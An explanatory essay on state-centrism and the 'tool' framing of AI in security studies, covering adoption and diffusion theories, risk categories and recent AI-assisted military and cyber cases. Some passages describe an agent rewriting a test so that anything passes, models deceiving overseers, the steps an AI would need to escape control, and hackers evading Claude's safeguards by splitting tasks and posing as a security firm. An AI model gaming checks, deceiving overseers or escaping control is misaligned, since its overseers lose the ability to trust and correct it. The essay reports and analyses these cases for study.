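# State-centrism and the tool framing of AI in security studies

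## The two assumptions: states as actors, AI as their instrument

Security studies is the branch of international relations that studies threats, the use of force and how governments manage both. Much of its work on artificial intelligence rests on two assumptions. State-centrism means treating states as the main actors and units of analysis in world politics. The tool framing means treating AI as an instrument whose effects follow from the aims and skill of its user. The two usually occur together and are together called "the framing" here. Analysts who hold both tend to worry about governments using AI to do harm, rivals racing to arm themselves with it, and wars that AI makes more likely or worse. They say less about AI systems that cause harm nobody intended. Scholars and officials disagree about whether that omission is a mistake.

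### The field and its boundaries

In *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (1991) defined the field as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force", and later disputes about its limits have often started from this definition. Its main subject is war, and Walt assumes that conflict between states is always possible. He observes that scholars in the field prefer to study things that national leaders can control, such as military doctrine, deterrence or the size of an army. He thinks this preference is appropriate because governments control military power.

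The nuclear age shaped this outlook. In Walt's account, strategists of the 1950s and early 1960s kept asking how states could use weapons of mass destruction as instruments of policy when any nuclear exchange might be ruinous. Their question contains both assumptions, that states are the actors and that the weapon is their instrument.

Other scholars wanted a wider field. In the textbook *Security Studies*, Paul Williams sums up the Cold War mainstream as a preoccupation with states, strategy, science and the status quo. He dates the main break to 1983, when Barry Buzan's *People, States and Fear* extended security to all human groups and to five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. Later writers replaced the state with individual people, or the planet, as the thing to protect. Walt objected that if pollution, child abuse and recessions all count as security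 threats, the field loses its coherence and gets no better at solving any of them.

The wider field of security studies includes hazards with no enemy behind them, especially environmental damage. These are a partial precedent for AI acting outside anyone's direction, but AI, unlike pollution, can change its behavior in response to efforts to control it.

### Why theorists simplify

The best-known defense of state-centrism as a modeling choice is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz starts from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no government stands above the states, so each must look after its own survival. He argued that this pressure makes states "like units". Whatever their constitutions, they all make laws, raise revenue and defend themselves, and they differ in how capable they are of doing so. The theory includes the distribution of power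 but leaves out ideology, leaders and domestic politics.

Waltz borrowed the method from economics. An economist can predict much about a market from the number and size of its firms without knowing who sits on their boards. Similarly, a theory that treats states as like units can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union armed themselves and gathered allies in similar ways despite their opposite domestic systems. Critics usually complain that this treats states like billiard balls, as slides for a 2024 course published by MIT OpenCourseWare put it.

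Waltz knew perfectly well that states were not the only actors. He defined the system by its major ones, as an economist defines a market by its largest firms, and he said what would make a different theory necessary: non-state actors that rivaled or surpassed the great powers, and not merely a few of the minor ones. Pointing out that companies or AI systems exist and matter is therefore no refutation. A critic working within Waltz's terms has to show that leaving them out gives wrong answers about how the system behaves. (Some theorists reject the starting point altogether, on philosophical grounds.)

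The security dilemma shows how much a theory this sparse can explain. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A state cannot be sure what its neighbor intends, or what the neighbor's next government will intend, so it arms for defense. The neighbor sees weapons that could also be used to attack and arms in turn, which seems to confirm the first state's fear.

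Jervis introduces this with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters hold their positions, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet each will stay only if confident that the rest will. Similarly, states that all want disarmament may still arm if they aren't confident that the others will disarm. Jervis found this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares what happens if only Britain builds, if only Russia builds and if both build, but its author never mentions the possibility that neither would.

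Jervis's larger example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet also threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis considers them half right, since Germany's navy was indeed an instrument against Britain, but German trade and colonies were also vulnerable to the British navy in any quarrel.

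The security dilemma is less severe for a state that can survive being cheated, because it can wait and see, so it arms less and alarms its neighbors less. Joe Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, sees no reason to discard the concept for AI, where many observers already see an arms race. The dilemma also shows that security studies has always been able to explain catastrophes without a malicious actor. But in Jervis's cases the fleets and railways do what their owners want, and the trouble comes from how governments interpret one another.

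### The tool framing as a separate assumption

The tool framing is the view that a technology's effects on world politics should be explained by who has it, what they want and how well they use it. People who hold this view can still think the technology is enormously important, dangerous or prone to break.

The assumption is common in realism, the school of international relations to which Waltz belongs. Leese and Hoijtink (2019), in *How (not) to talk about technology*, find that realists treat technology mainly as a tool that enhances state power, for example by extending the range of missiles or making factories more efficient. They trace this view to a 1949 work by the sociologist William Ogburn, who credited early steam power with helping Britain become the leading power of the nineteenth century. The MIT slides present much the same rule to students, that technology matters to the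 extent that it shifts power.

However, a theorist can accept state-centrism without the tool framing, or the reverse. Liberal theorists, as Leese and Hoijtink describe them, give large roles to corporations, international organizations and campaign groups, and some have noted that information technology has strengthened criminal and terrorist networks. This last view drops state-centrism but still treats the technology as a tool. A theorist could also keep states at the center while allowing that an AI system might act on its own. Since each assumption can be accepted or rejected, there are four combinations.

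In the standard case, a state uses AI as a tool. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives an example from code-breaking. Half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and perhaps a million dollars developing one long-shot idea for factoring large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much encryption. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction, can generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. A government could buy such attempts in bulk, using AI labor to pursue its own aim.

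*Non-state groups using tools.* The same paper reports that small groups have already used AI to persuade people and make convincing deepfakes, and that there are early signs it could help create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. In November 2025 it judged that AI did not yet enable such groups to seriously threaten a nation's survival, but warned that this might reflect only the state of the technology at the time.

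Generous and colleagues describe a powerful AI outside human control as a new class of threat actor. They write that defense planning concentrates on "state and non-state humans" and that such an AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. In this account, the state is still the party that needs defending, but its adversary is an AI that no one is using as a tool.

Both assumptions fit some scenarios badly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes one that Kulveit and others set out in 2025. Economies, cultures and states come to depend less and less on human participation, and incentives pull them away from what people want, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen, and the state itself moves away from what people want. An article published by E-International Relations makes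 a related but milder claim that large technical systems take on "quasi-actor qualities" because they shape what everyone else is able to do.

An analyst can use different combinations for different purposes. The policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) covers three of them, naming rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems as threats to national security.

### Misuse, accident and structure

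Specialists in AI risk more often sort dangers by their causes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for adding a structural perspective to the usual division at the time between misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that people or states deliberately cause with AI, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Structural risk is harm produced by the incentives and competition around AI, with no single culprit or malfunction.

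Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by imagining one agent behaving differently. If the malicious user lost access or the engineer were more careful, the danger of misuse or accident would fall considerably, but a structural danger would stay about the same. They illustrate this with Europe's railways in 1914, which ran as intended. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization and so helped bring on a war that many of them entered defensively.

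Their AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, even a defensively minded state might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve no AI weapons.

The categories overlap in practice, because what looks like an accident can have a structural cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the program at the time.

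Negligence also fits the scheme poorly. In an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one participant observed that a catastrophe might well come from negligence, which is neither deliberate nor blameless. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault.

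Misuse and structural risk fit the framing easily, because misuse depends on who uses the tool and structural risk closely resembles the security dilemma. "Accident" is harder to fit because it covers both a faulty sensor and a system that works against its operators. More recent lists often replace "accident" with misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

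### What "independent danger" can mean

Independent danger is harm that results from what an AI system does and that no person or state intended. A war that grows out of mutual fear does not qualify, because that harm comes from what governments do. The term still covers very different situations, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

One is plain malfunction, where the system fails at its task, for example by mistaking a truck for open sky or an airliner for a bomber. The tool framing easily accommodates this, because rifles jam and reactors leak, and people still regard them as equipment.

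The tool framing has more trouble accounting for an AI system that pursues an unintended goal than for one that malfunctions. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a failing software test pass, and the agent rewrites the test so that anything passes it. No part of the system has broken, but it has competently produced a result the programmer did not want. An analyst who knew only the programmer's aims would have predicted something else. "Goal" here means the outcome toward which the system's behavior tends, even when circumstances change, and need not imply consciousness or desire. Greater capability usually makes a system safer when the concern is malfunction, but it can make the pursuit of an unintended goal more harmful. Generous and colleagues cite research in which large models deceived their human overseers and hid their objectives.

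The gravest possibility is loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and regaining it is very costly or impossible. An agent that cheats on a test and is soon switched off has not escaped control. To escape, it would need further abilities, such as copying itself to other computers, paying for computing power and evading a search. Chin and colleagues report a proposal by Stix and others to grade such events by severity and persistence, but Chin and colleagues' own definition is much broader. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it without any AI gaining it, and they conclude that the potential for this has existed for a long time. Their definition helps with the slow drift Kulveit and others describe, but it counts so many situations as loss of control that the term no longer identifies the danger in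 dispute.

Evidence of malfunction, unintended goals or lasting escape is not evidence of the other two. Malfunctions are routine in every technology and are weak evidence about a system's goals, and a system can pursue the wrong goal without being able to resist correction. Malfunctions hardly count against either assumption. Unintended goals count against the tool framing but not against state-centrism. A lasting escape would count against state-centrism too, but only if the system came to command resources on the scale of a great power's, which is the condition Waltz set for any rival to the state.

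Writers on AI and security take roughly five positions on the assumptions that states are the actors and AI is their instrument. Some fold AI into theories of national power as a general-purpose technology, which spreads through many sectors as electricity did. Others defend the framing as correct, criticize it for leaving out AI as an independent source of danger, or try to extend state-based theory to AI that no one controls. A last group rejects both assumptions. These writers disagree about whether AI systems behave as instruments, whether states control them, and whether the framing changes what analysts notice.

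## AI as a general-purpose technology in theories of national power

The most developed version of the framing comes from political scientists who study how new technologies shift power between states. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology and ask which countries will gain most from it. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University have done much of this work. Both think a country gains from AI mainly by using it well, regardless of who invented it. They disagree about whether AI will help weaker militaries catch up.

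### Horowitz on adoption

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argued that AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity than a weapon. Unlike a missile, which exists to destroy a target, electricity has no single purpose and becomes part of many other technologies. Horowitz calls such a technology an "enabler". Image recognition is one of his examples. Much the same software can tag vacation photos, identify products in a store or search drone footage for the US military, as Project Maven aimed to do.

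Because an enabler has many uses, its effect depends heavily on what organizations do with it. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were committed to battleships and wanted planes mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They saw that a carrier could serve as a moving airfield, and they used it to transform naval warfare. Horowitz warned that the United States could end up in Britain's position with AI.

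Horowitz had already developed a general theory of such cases, adoption-capacity theory, in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to an online *Book Review* of the work, whether a state adopts a major military innovation depends on the money and organizational capital that adoption requires. A summary from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, also titled *The Diffusion of Military Power*, describes organizational capital as the ability to change recruiting, training or operations.

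The two requirements favor different countries. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich militaries buy it and stay ahead. If it requires major reorganization, a leading military may fail to adopt it even when it can easily afford to. This is more likely when the innovation changes what the military sees as its main job, or threatens the status of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. Horowitz considers such failures a key way the balance of power changes. Carrier warfare required both heavy spending and major reorganization, and the Soviet Union tried for decades to master it without success.

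In the 2018 article, Horowitz adapted the theory to AI by asking how a technology might change fighting, which militaries can reorganize to use it, and how fast it will spread. A technology's effect on fighting can depend on its spread. Machine guns helped the attacker when only one side had them, but when both sides had them, along with barbed wire, they helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

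Horowitz expected militaries to reorganize much more easily for some uses of AI than for others. Software that reads drone footage threatens nobody's career, but large swarms of cheap drones might, because they could replace small numbers of expensive piloted aircraft. The US Navy's experimental X-47B drone could take off from carriers and land on them by itself, but the Navy had already passed over an advanced armed drone based on it and spent the money on a refueling drone that supports piloted jets. Horowitz cites this decision as a case of bureaucratic resistance.

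How fast AI spreads determines how long the first country to use it keeps its advantage. Horowitz described two possibilities and did not choose between them. If the important military uses grow out of commercial products, companies everywhere will copy one another for profit, governments will draw on those companies, and a lead will be hard to keep. Railroads spread this way in the nineteenth century. They had great military value, but merchants wanted them too, so many countries built dense networks and none kept a lasting advantage. If the most important uses have no civilian counterpart, as might be the case for software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, rivals would have to steal or reinvent them, and the first adopter would keep its lead longer.

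The cost of computing could also determine which countries benefit most from AI. Training an advanced system takes a lot of expensive hardware, but running it takes far less. If training stays too expensive for most countries, AI will mainly help those that are already rich.

Horowitz expected security dilemmas whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, states will fear falling behind for good, and if it spreads quickly, they will feel they must race just to keep up. They will also find it harder to observe a rival's progress with software than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so they may assume the worst.

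Horowitz limited his 2018 analysis to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one constrained task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He thought these systems were the most likely to affect militaries over the following two decades. He set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but doubted that any country could get far enough ahead in it to lock in its lead. He later developed these doubts into an argument against organizing policy around AGI. The AI agents that the Los Alamos paper describes are already too versatile to count as narrow by his 2018 definition.

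### Ding on diffusion

Ding developed his theory of economic power in opposition to an older explanation of how countries rise. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economy because it dominated new industries such as consumer electronics and semiconductors. Their fear followed from the leading-sector account, in which a country that pioneers a few fast-growing industries earns near-monopoly profits and converts its lead into national power. The usual example is Germany, whose chemical industry led the world in the late nineteenth century.

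In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that this account misreads the industrial revolutions. Five scholars discuss his theory, and Ding responds, in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*.

The mechanism begins when a general-purpose technology appears, which may happen in any country. At first the technology does little for productivity, because each industry has to adapt it to its own work. A textile mill and a railroad need different electric motors, for example, and engineers have to design both. The speed of this work depends on what Ding calls "skill infrastructure", the education and training systems that produce large numbers of competent engineers. A country with many such engineers can use the technology in more industries sooner. Decades later its productivity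 rises across the whole economy, and if the rise is large enough, the country overtakes its rivals.

Ding and Horowitz use the word "diffusion" differently. Horowitz is mainly interested in how an innovation spreads from one military to another. Ding defined diffusion on a podcast from the European trade policy research center ECIPE (2025) as the spread of a technology across a population of users. For a general-purpose technology, that population includes nearly every sector of a country's economy. The two kinds of diffusion can happen at different speeds, so an invention might reach every country within a few years and still take decades to change how any one of them works.

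Ding applies the theory to three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain did well because mechanization spread through many industries, helped by trade associations and evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the second, Germany had celebrated chemists, but the United States spread machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes more widely and became the leading economy. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics while American firms made wider use of computers, and Japan never overtook the United States. Ding also tests statistically, across a larger group of countries, whether those with better software engineering training adopted computers faster.

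Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, think the Japanese case strongly supports Ding, because the rival theories predict different results there. If dominating new industries were enough, Japan should have become the leading power.

David Kang, another reviewer, thinks the explanation is simpler. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match American total output. Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger, with a GDP per person that peaked at about 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s and a total GDP that reached 71 percent. His measure of power combines size with efficiency, so Japan did not have to match the United States in size alone. Kang's objection still weakens Ding's case, because a faster spread of computers might not have closed the remaining gap.

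The theory leads Ding to expect that the United States is better placed than China in AI. An analyst who relied on leading sectors would probably watch China's research spending, publications and patents, which have grown quickly. Ding gives more weight to training and to how many ordinary firms use the technology. More institutions in the United States than in China meet a basic quality standard for AI training, according to *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, an interview with Ding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He therefore advises Washington to train more engineers and help smaller companies use AI instead of concentrating on keeping advanced technology from China. He also opposes turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of engineers.

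### The electricity case

Ding and Allan Dafoe, of the AI company DeepMind, extended this reasoning to armed forces in *Engines of power* (2023). The paper defines a general-purpose technology by three features: great potential for continual improvement, a wide variety of uses in many sectors, and dependence on changes in related technologies for its full benefits. Aircraft engines kept improving but do not qualify, because their range of uses was limited.

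If militaries resemble economies in this respect, a general-purpose technology should affect them through many small applications, and also indirectly, by making the factories that supply them more productive. The largest effects should come late. Ding and Dafoe add that militaries able to draw on a strong civilian industry will have the most to gain, because most of the talent and development will be there.

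They test these expectations on electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. Armies and navies used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns, rather than for the electrical weapons that observers at the time expected. In 1911, for example, an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would explode enemy ammunition stores without warning. The dreadnought, the battleship that made older ones obsolete, relied on electrical communications and range finders to aim its heavy guns from far away. Electricity also made mass production possible, and during the First World War the American government restricted civilian use of power in major industrial centers so that arms factories would have enough.

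The effects arrived slowly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio by 1900, but Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard their ships.

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to see who benefited from electricity. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, subsidized companies, built advanced electric mines and in 1904 jammed the radios of Japanese battleships. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical firms, and when the First World War cut off imports, its industry could not make the missing parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had just 25 telephones. The Germans had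 access to Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Britain, whose military could recruit from a large civilian industry, used radio intelligence to track German submarines.

Russia was poorer than Britain, which might explain the whole difference, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines. These were new in the same years but had few civilian uses. If poverty or a backward military culture were the cause, Russia should have done equally badly with submarines, but it came much closer to Britain. It had 18 before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer. The comparison makes their explanation more convincing, but it is not a clean control because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a main weakness of Russian submarines was their dependence on Germany for diesel-electric engines, which itself resulted from Russia's weak electrical industry. They also describe the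 study as a single case.

Based on this history, Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in autonomous weapons. They think other scholars, including Horowitz, expect major military effects too soon. Electricity took about four decades to change American factories. If AI takes as long, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe date military electrification as lasting until the Second World War, which would suggest an even later date for AI. But they also cite evidence that the wait has become shorter with each new technology. Their prediction is about how long organizations take to absorb AI, so rapid improvement in the systems does not refute it.

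They also disagree with Horowitz's suggestion that AI based on commercial products could narrow the gaps between militaries. Buying one generator did not electrify an army, and a military that obtains a good AI model may likewise be unable to use it widely without many engineers. If the countries with the strongest militaries also have the strongest AI industries, they may keep or even increase their lead. Horowitz could accept much of this, since his own theory implies that having a technology differs from being able to use it. The main disagreement is over whether AI's commercial origins make it easier for militaries to use widely.

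### Where AI enters each theory

A theory of this kind links an outcome to a short list of causes, and its variables are the things that can differ from case to case. The three theories have the following structure.

| Theory | Outcome to be explained | Causes | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, adoption capacity | Which militaries adopt an innovation, and how the balance of power changes | Financial cost and the organizational change required | A technology that militaries must pay for and reorganize around |
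| Ding, diffusion | Which great power becomes the leading economy | Training systems that spread a technology through many sectors | A technology that engineers adapt to each sector and that raises productivity |
| Ding and Dafoe, military transformation | Which militaries become more effective, how and when | Access to a strong civilian industry, its talent and its infrastructure | An input to many military systems and to the factories that supply them |

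Some properties of AI matter in these three theories, including its price, its complexity and its range of uses, but none of the theories has a variable for what an AI system does once it is in use. All three would give the same forecast for two systems that cost the same, suit the same tasks and require the same training, even if one did what its operators wanted and the other competently pursued something else.

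Horowitz comes closest to including such a variable. He notes that commanders are more likely to trust and use a technology that works in predictable and explainable ways, and he expects operators to reject AI that is less reliable than their existing equipment. Bad behavior can therefore slow adoption, but only if operators notice it beforehand. A military that adopted a system that only seemed reliable would count as a successful adopter. Horowitz acknowledges this simplification when he imagines China gaining an advantage in Asia with better battle-management software, adding that the scenario assumes the algorithms operate as designed.

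### The limits of the analogy

Electricity does not plan or pursue goals. Faulty wiring can burn down a ship, but it will not rewrite the inspection report so that the ship passes, as the agent in the earlier example rewrote the failing test. Horowitz's definitions of AI include an artificial agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, but the pursuit of goals has no role in his explanation of AI's effects. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that autonomy is a distinctive characteristic of some AI systems, and they write that the lessons of electricity apply only as far as the two technologies, and the international conditions around them, are comparable.

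Defenders of these theories can answer that the theories are meant to explain why power shifts between states, so leaving out other dangers is not a flaw. Horowitz explicitly set aside accidents and hacking, along with AGI. Dafoe has also argued, with a coauthor, for adding structural risk to the usual categories of AI danger. Ding studied accidents separately in *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines how software contributes to military accidents, starting from cases such as the navigation system of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and the computerized warning systems that produced nuclear near-misses during the Cold War. He warns that future military systems using AI could fail with devastating consequences. However, he traces the danger to flaws in how militaries buy and develop software, so AI is still a faulty tool in his account, and its makers' procedures are the cause.

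This reply is sound as long as the behavior of AI systems does not greatly affect the outcomes the theories try to explain, which is the standard Waltz set for his own simplifications. But these theories generally treat wider use of AI as a gain in strength, and ignoring how the systems behave could make that conclusion wrong. If countries adopted AI throughout their logistics, intelligence and factories, and the systems shared a tendency to pursue the wrong outcome under pressure, the country that had adopted AI most widely would have the most to lose. Electricity also created dependence, and Allied planners in the Second World War made German power supplies one of their highest bombing priorities. That weakness had to be exploited by an enemy, however, while AI might cause harm without one. An analyst who measured only adoption would record the dependence as strength until something went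 wrong. The likelihood of such harm depends on how AI systems behave, which none of the three theories was designed to assess.

### The 2025 reassessment

The *Asia Policy* roundtable of October 2025 reconsiders Ding's theory without testing it on new data. Daniel Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors but doubts that the theory is much use today. He argues that analysts can apply it only in hindsight unless they can identify a general-purpose technology before its effects appear. He also thinks that few politicians will invest in something that takes decades to produce benefits, and that Ding says too little about the political fights over who wins and loses.

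Ding answers that some early identification is possible. One method counts how many classes of patents use words related to a technology, since a technology with many uses should appear in many classes. He agrees that the politics needs more research and suggests that decentralized systems may respond better to changing demand for engineers. He leaves the difficulty of following his advice to policymakers, saying that his own job was to explain how technological revolutions affect great powers. In Good Authority's December 2025 podcast episode *Who will win the AI race?*, he still argued that leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on spreading a technology widely.

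Victor Seow, a historian of technology, raises the problem of measuring adoption. Governments decide what counts as success, and systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven in practice, and their results are easy to overstate. This applies to any technology, but the problem is worse when officials cannot easily tell whether a system is doing what they think it is.

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and makes "its own self-replication" the main cause of its spread. Ding's response does not address this question. In his theory, a technology spreads slowly because people must learn to adapt it, and the country with the most engineers has the advantage. If AI systems can do much of the adapting themselves, a country with few engineers might make up for the shortage with computing power, and the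 delay could be much shorter than four decades. AI would only need to be able to do an engineer's work, not to have aims of its own. Institutions might still cause delays, since the naval officers who resisted radio were worried about their authority, and having more engineers would not have changed their minds.

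## The case that the framing is correct

Horowitz's and Ding's theories leave out how AI systems behave. This matters little if human decisions explain nearly everything AI does in world politics, and several writers have given good reasons to think they do. Between them, they argue that serious harm involving AI has so far come from people's choices, that institutions and physical constraints slow the effects of even very good technology, that planning for AGI distracts governments from using the AI they have, and that even an extremely capable AI would probably leave nuclear deterrence intact. These claims come from different authors, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

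### The record of harm

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the US military first used AI to select targets on a large scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). In Pentagon demonstrations, a user picks a target that the AI has detected, compares the nearby forces by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and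 What Does It Do?*).

On the first day, an American missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts run as high as 175. Early reporting mostly blamed people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and others who knew about the bombing campaign. They thought the site had probably been on a target list the US had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet.

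Three sources told CNN in July that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Reports in September about the Pentagon's inquiry attributed a larger role to AI. According to a summary by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), American officials told reporters that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. They said an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. They also said some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

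Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. By November 26 the Pentagon still had not published its findings.

The dispute is about how to divide the blame among analysts, commanders and software, and nobody in it suggests that Maven had an aim of its own. On the account least favorable to Maven, the software recommended a target from a bad record, and people wrongly trusted it to check that record. Such a failure fits easily within the tool framing. Policy choices mattered too. ProPublica found that, the year before, Trump administration officials had stalled a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser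 on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent such harm, and therefore don't get them.

In espionage, too, it is easy to see people directing AI, even when the AI does most of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers chose the targets and built the software that directed the agent. To get around its safeguards, they split the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defenses. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in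 at perhaps four to six important decision points per campaign. A few of the break-ins succeeded, though Claude made the operation less effective by making up login details and presenting public information as secret.

The influence operations that OpenAI described in October 2026 involved more human organization. According to the cybersecurity outlet The Record, Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and ran a sham research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly a hundred articles published under those names, including republished ones. Some of the Russian claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them, but few people seemed to notice the Iranian group's AI-written comments on social media.

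However, this record is weaker evidence for the framing than it looks. Somebody builds and switches on every AI system, so an investigator can find a human choice behind any harm it causes, even a loss of control. The tool framing makes a stronger claim, that the aims and skill of the users explain the result. The cases above mostly fit that claim. But evidence favors one view over another only if that view made the evidence more likely. Most of the systems in these cases could not have caused great harm by themselves, so the record would look much the same whether or not more capable systems were dangerous. (AI agents have also taken actions that nobody asked for, though with little known damage so far.)

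People are also making fewer of the decisions. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review each target, which makes meaningful human control harder. If hackers make only half a dozen important decisions in a campaign, the result depends more on how the AI behaves between those decisions.

Defenders of the framing can reply that governments have to rank dangers by the available evidence, and that paying attention to ordinary failures has worked well. Three months before the Iran war, Lindsay (2025) argued in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that AI's real security problems have more to do with "normal organizations and politics" than with superintelligence. The dangers he listed included overconfidence in automation and long, bloody wars that AI fails to win. According to O'Connor, Iran was still attacking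 American forces by November 2026, and the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington in July that the military had nearly run out of designated targets. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for victory.

### Institutions and physical bottlenecks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect people to stay in charge of AI. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still transform society. They mean the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They contrast their view with utopian and dystopian predictions, which both tend to treat AI like a separate species.

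Their argument depends on separating several stages of technological change. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and eventually people and organizations change how they work. Narayanan's slides on the essay use large language models as an example. Companies have turned the models into code editors, and individuals use those editors to make simple apps. The last stage would be software tailored closely to each person. Narayanan warns that testing a model does not show whether the products based on it are useful.

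The later stages are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of the essay's examples is the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow the use of AI wherever errors are this serious.

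Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to control. They argue that an AI system's capability is different from its power to change the world, and that people can decide how much power to give it. A company can limit an AI agent's permissions, monitor and audit its actions, and install fail-safes that stop it. These methods can work even if the agent's goals differ from its owner's. In a May 2025 follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argued that no level of capability would produce sudden effects.

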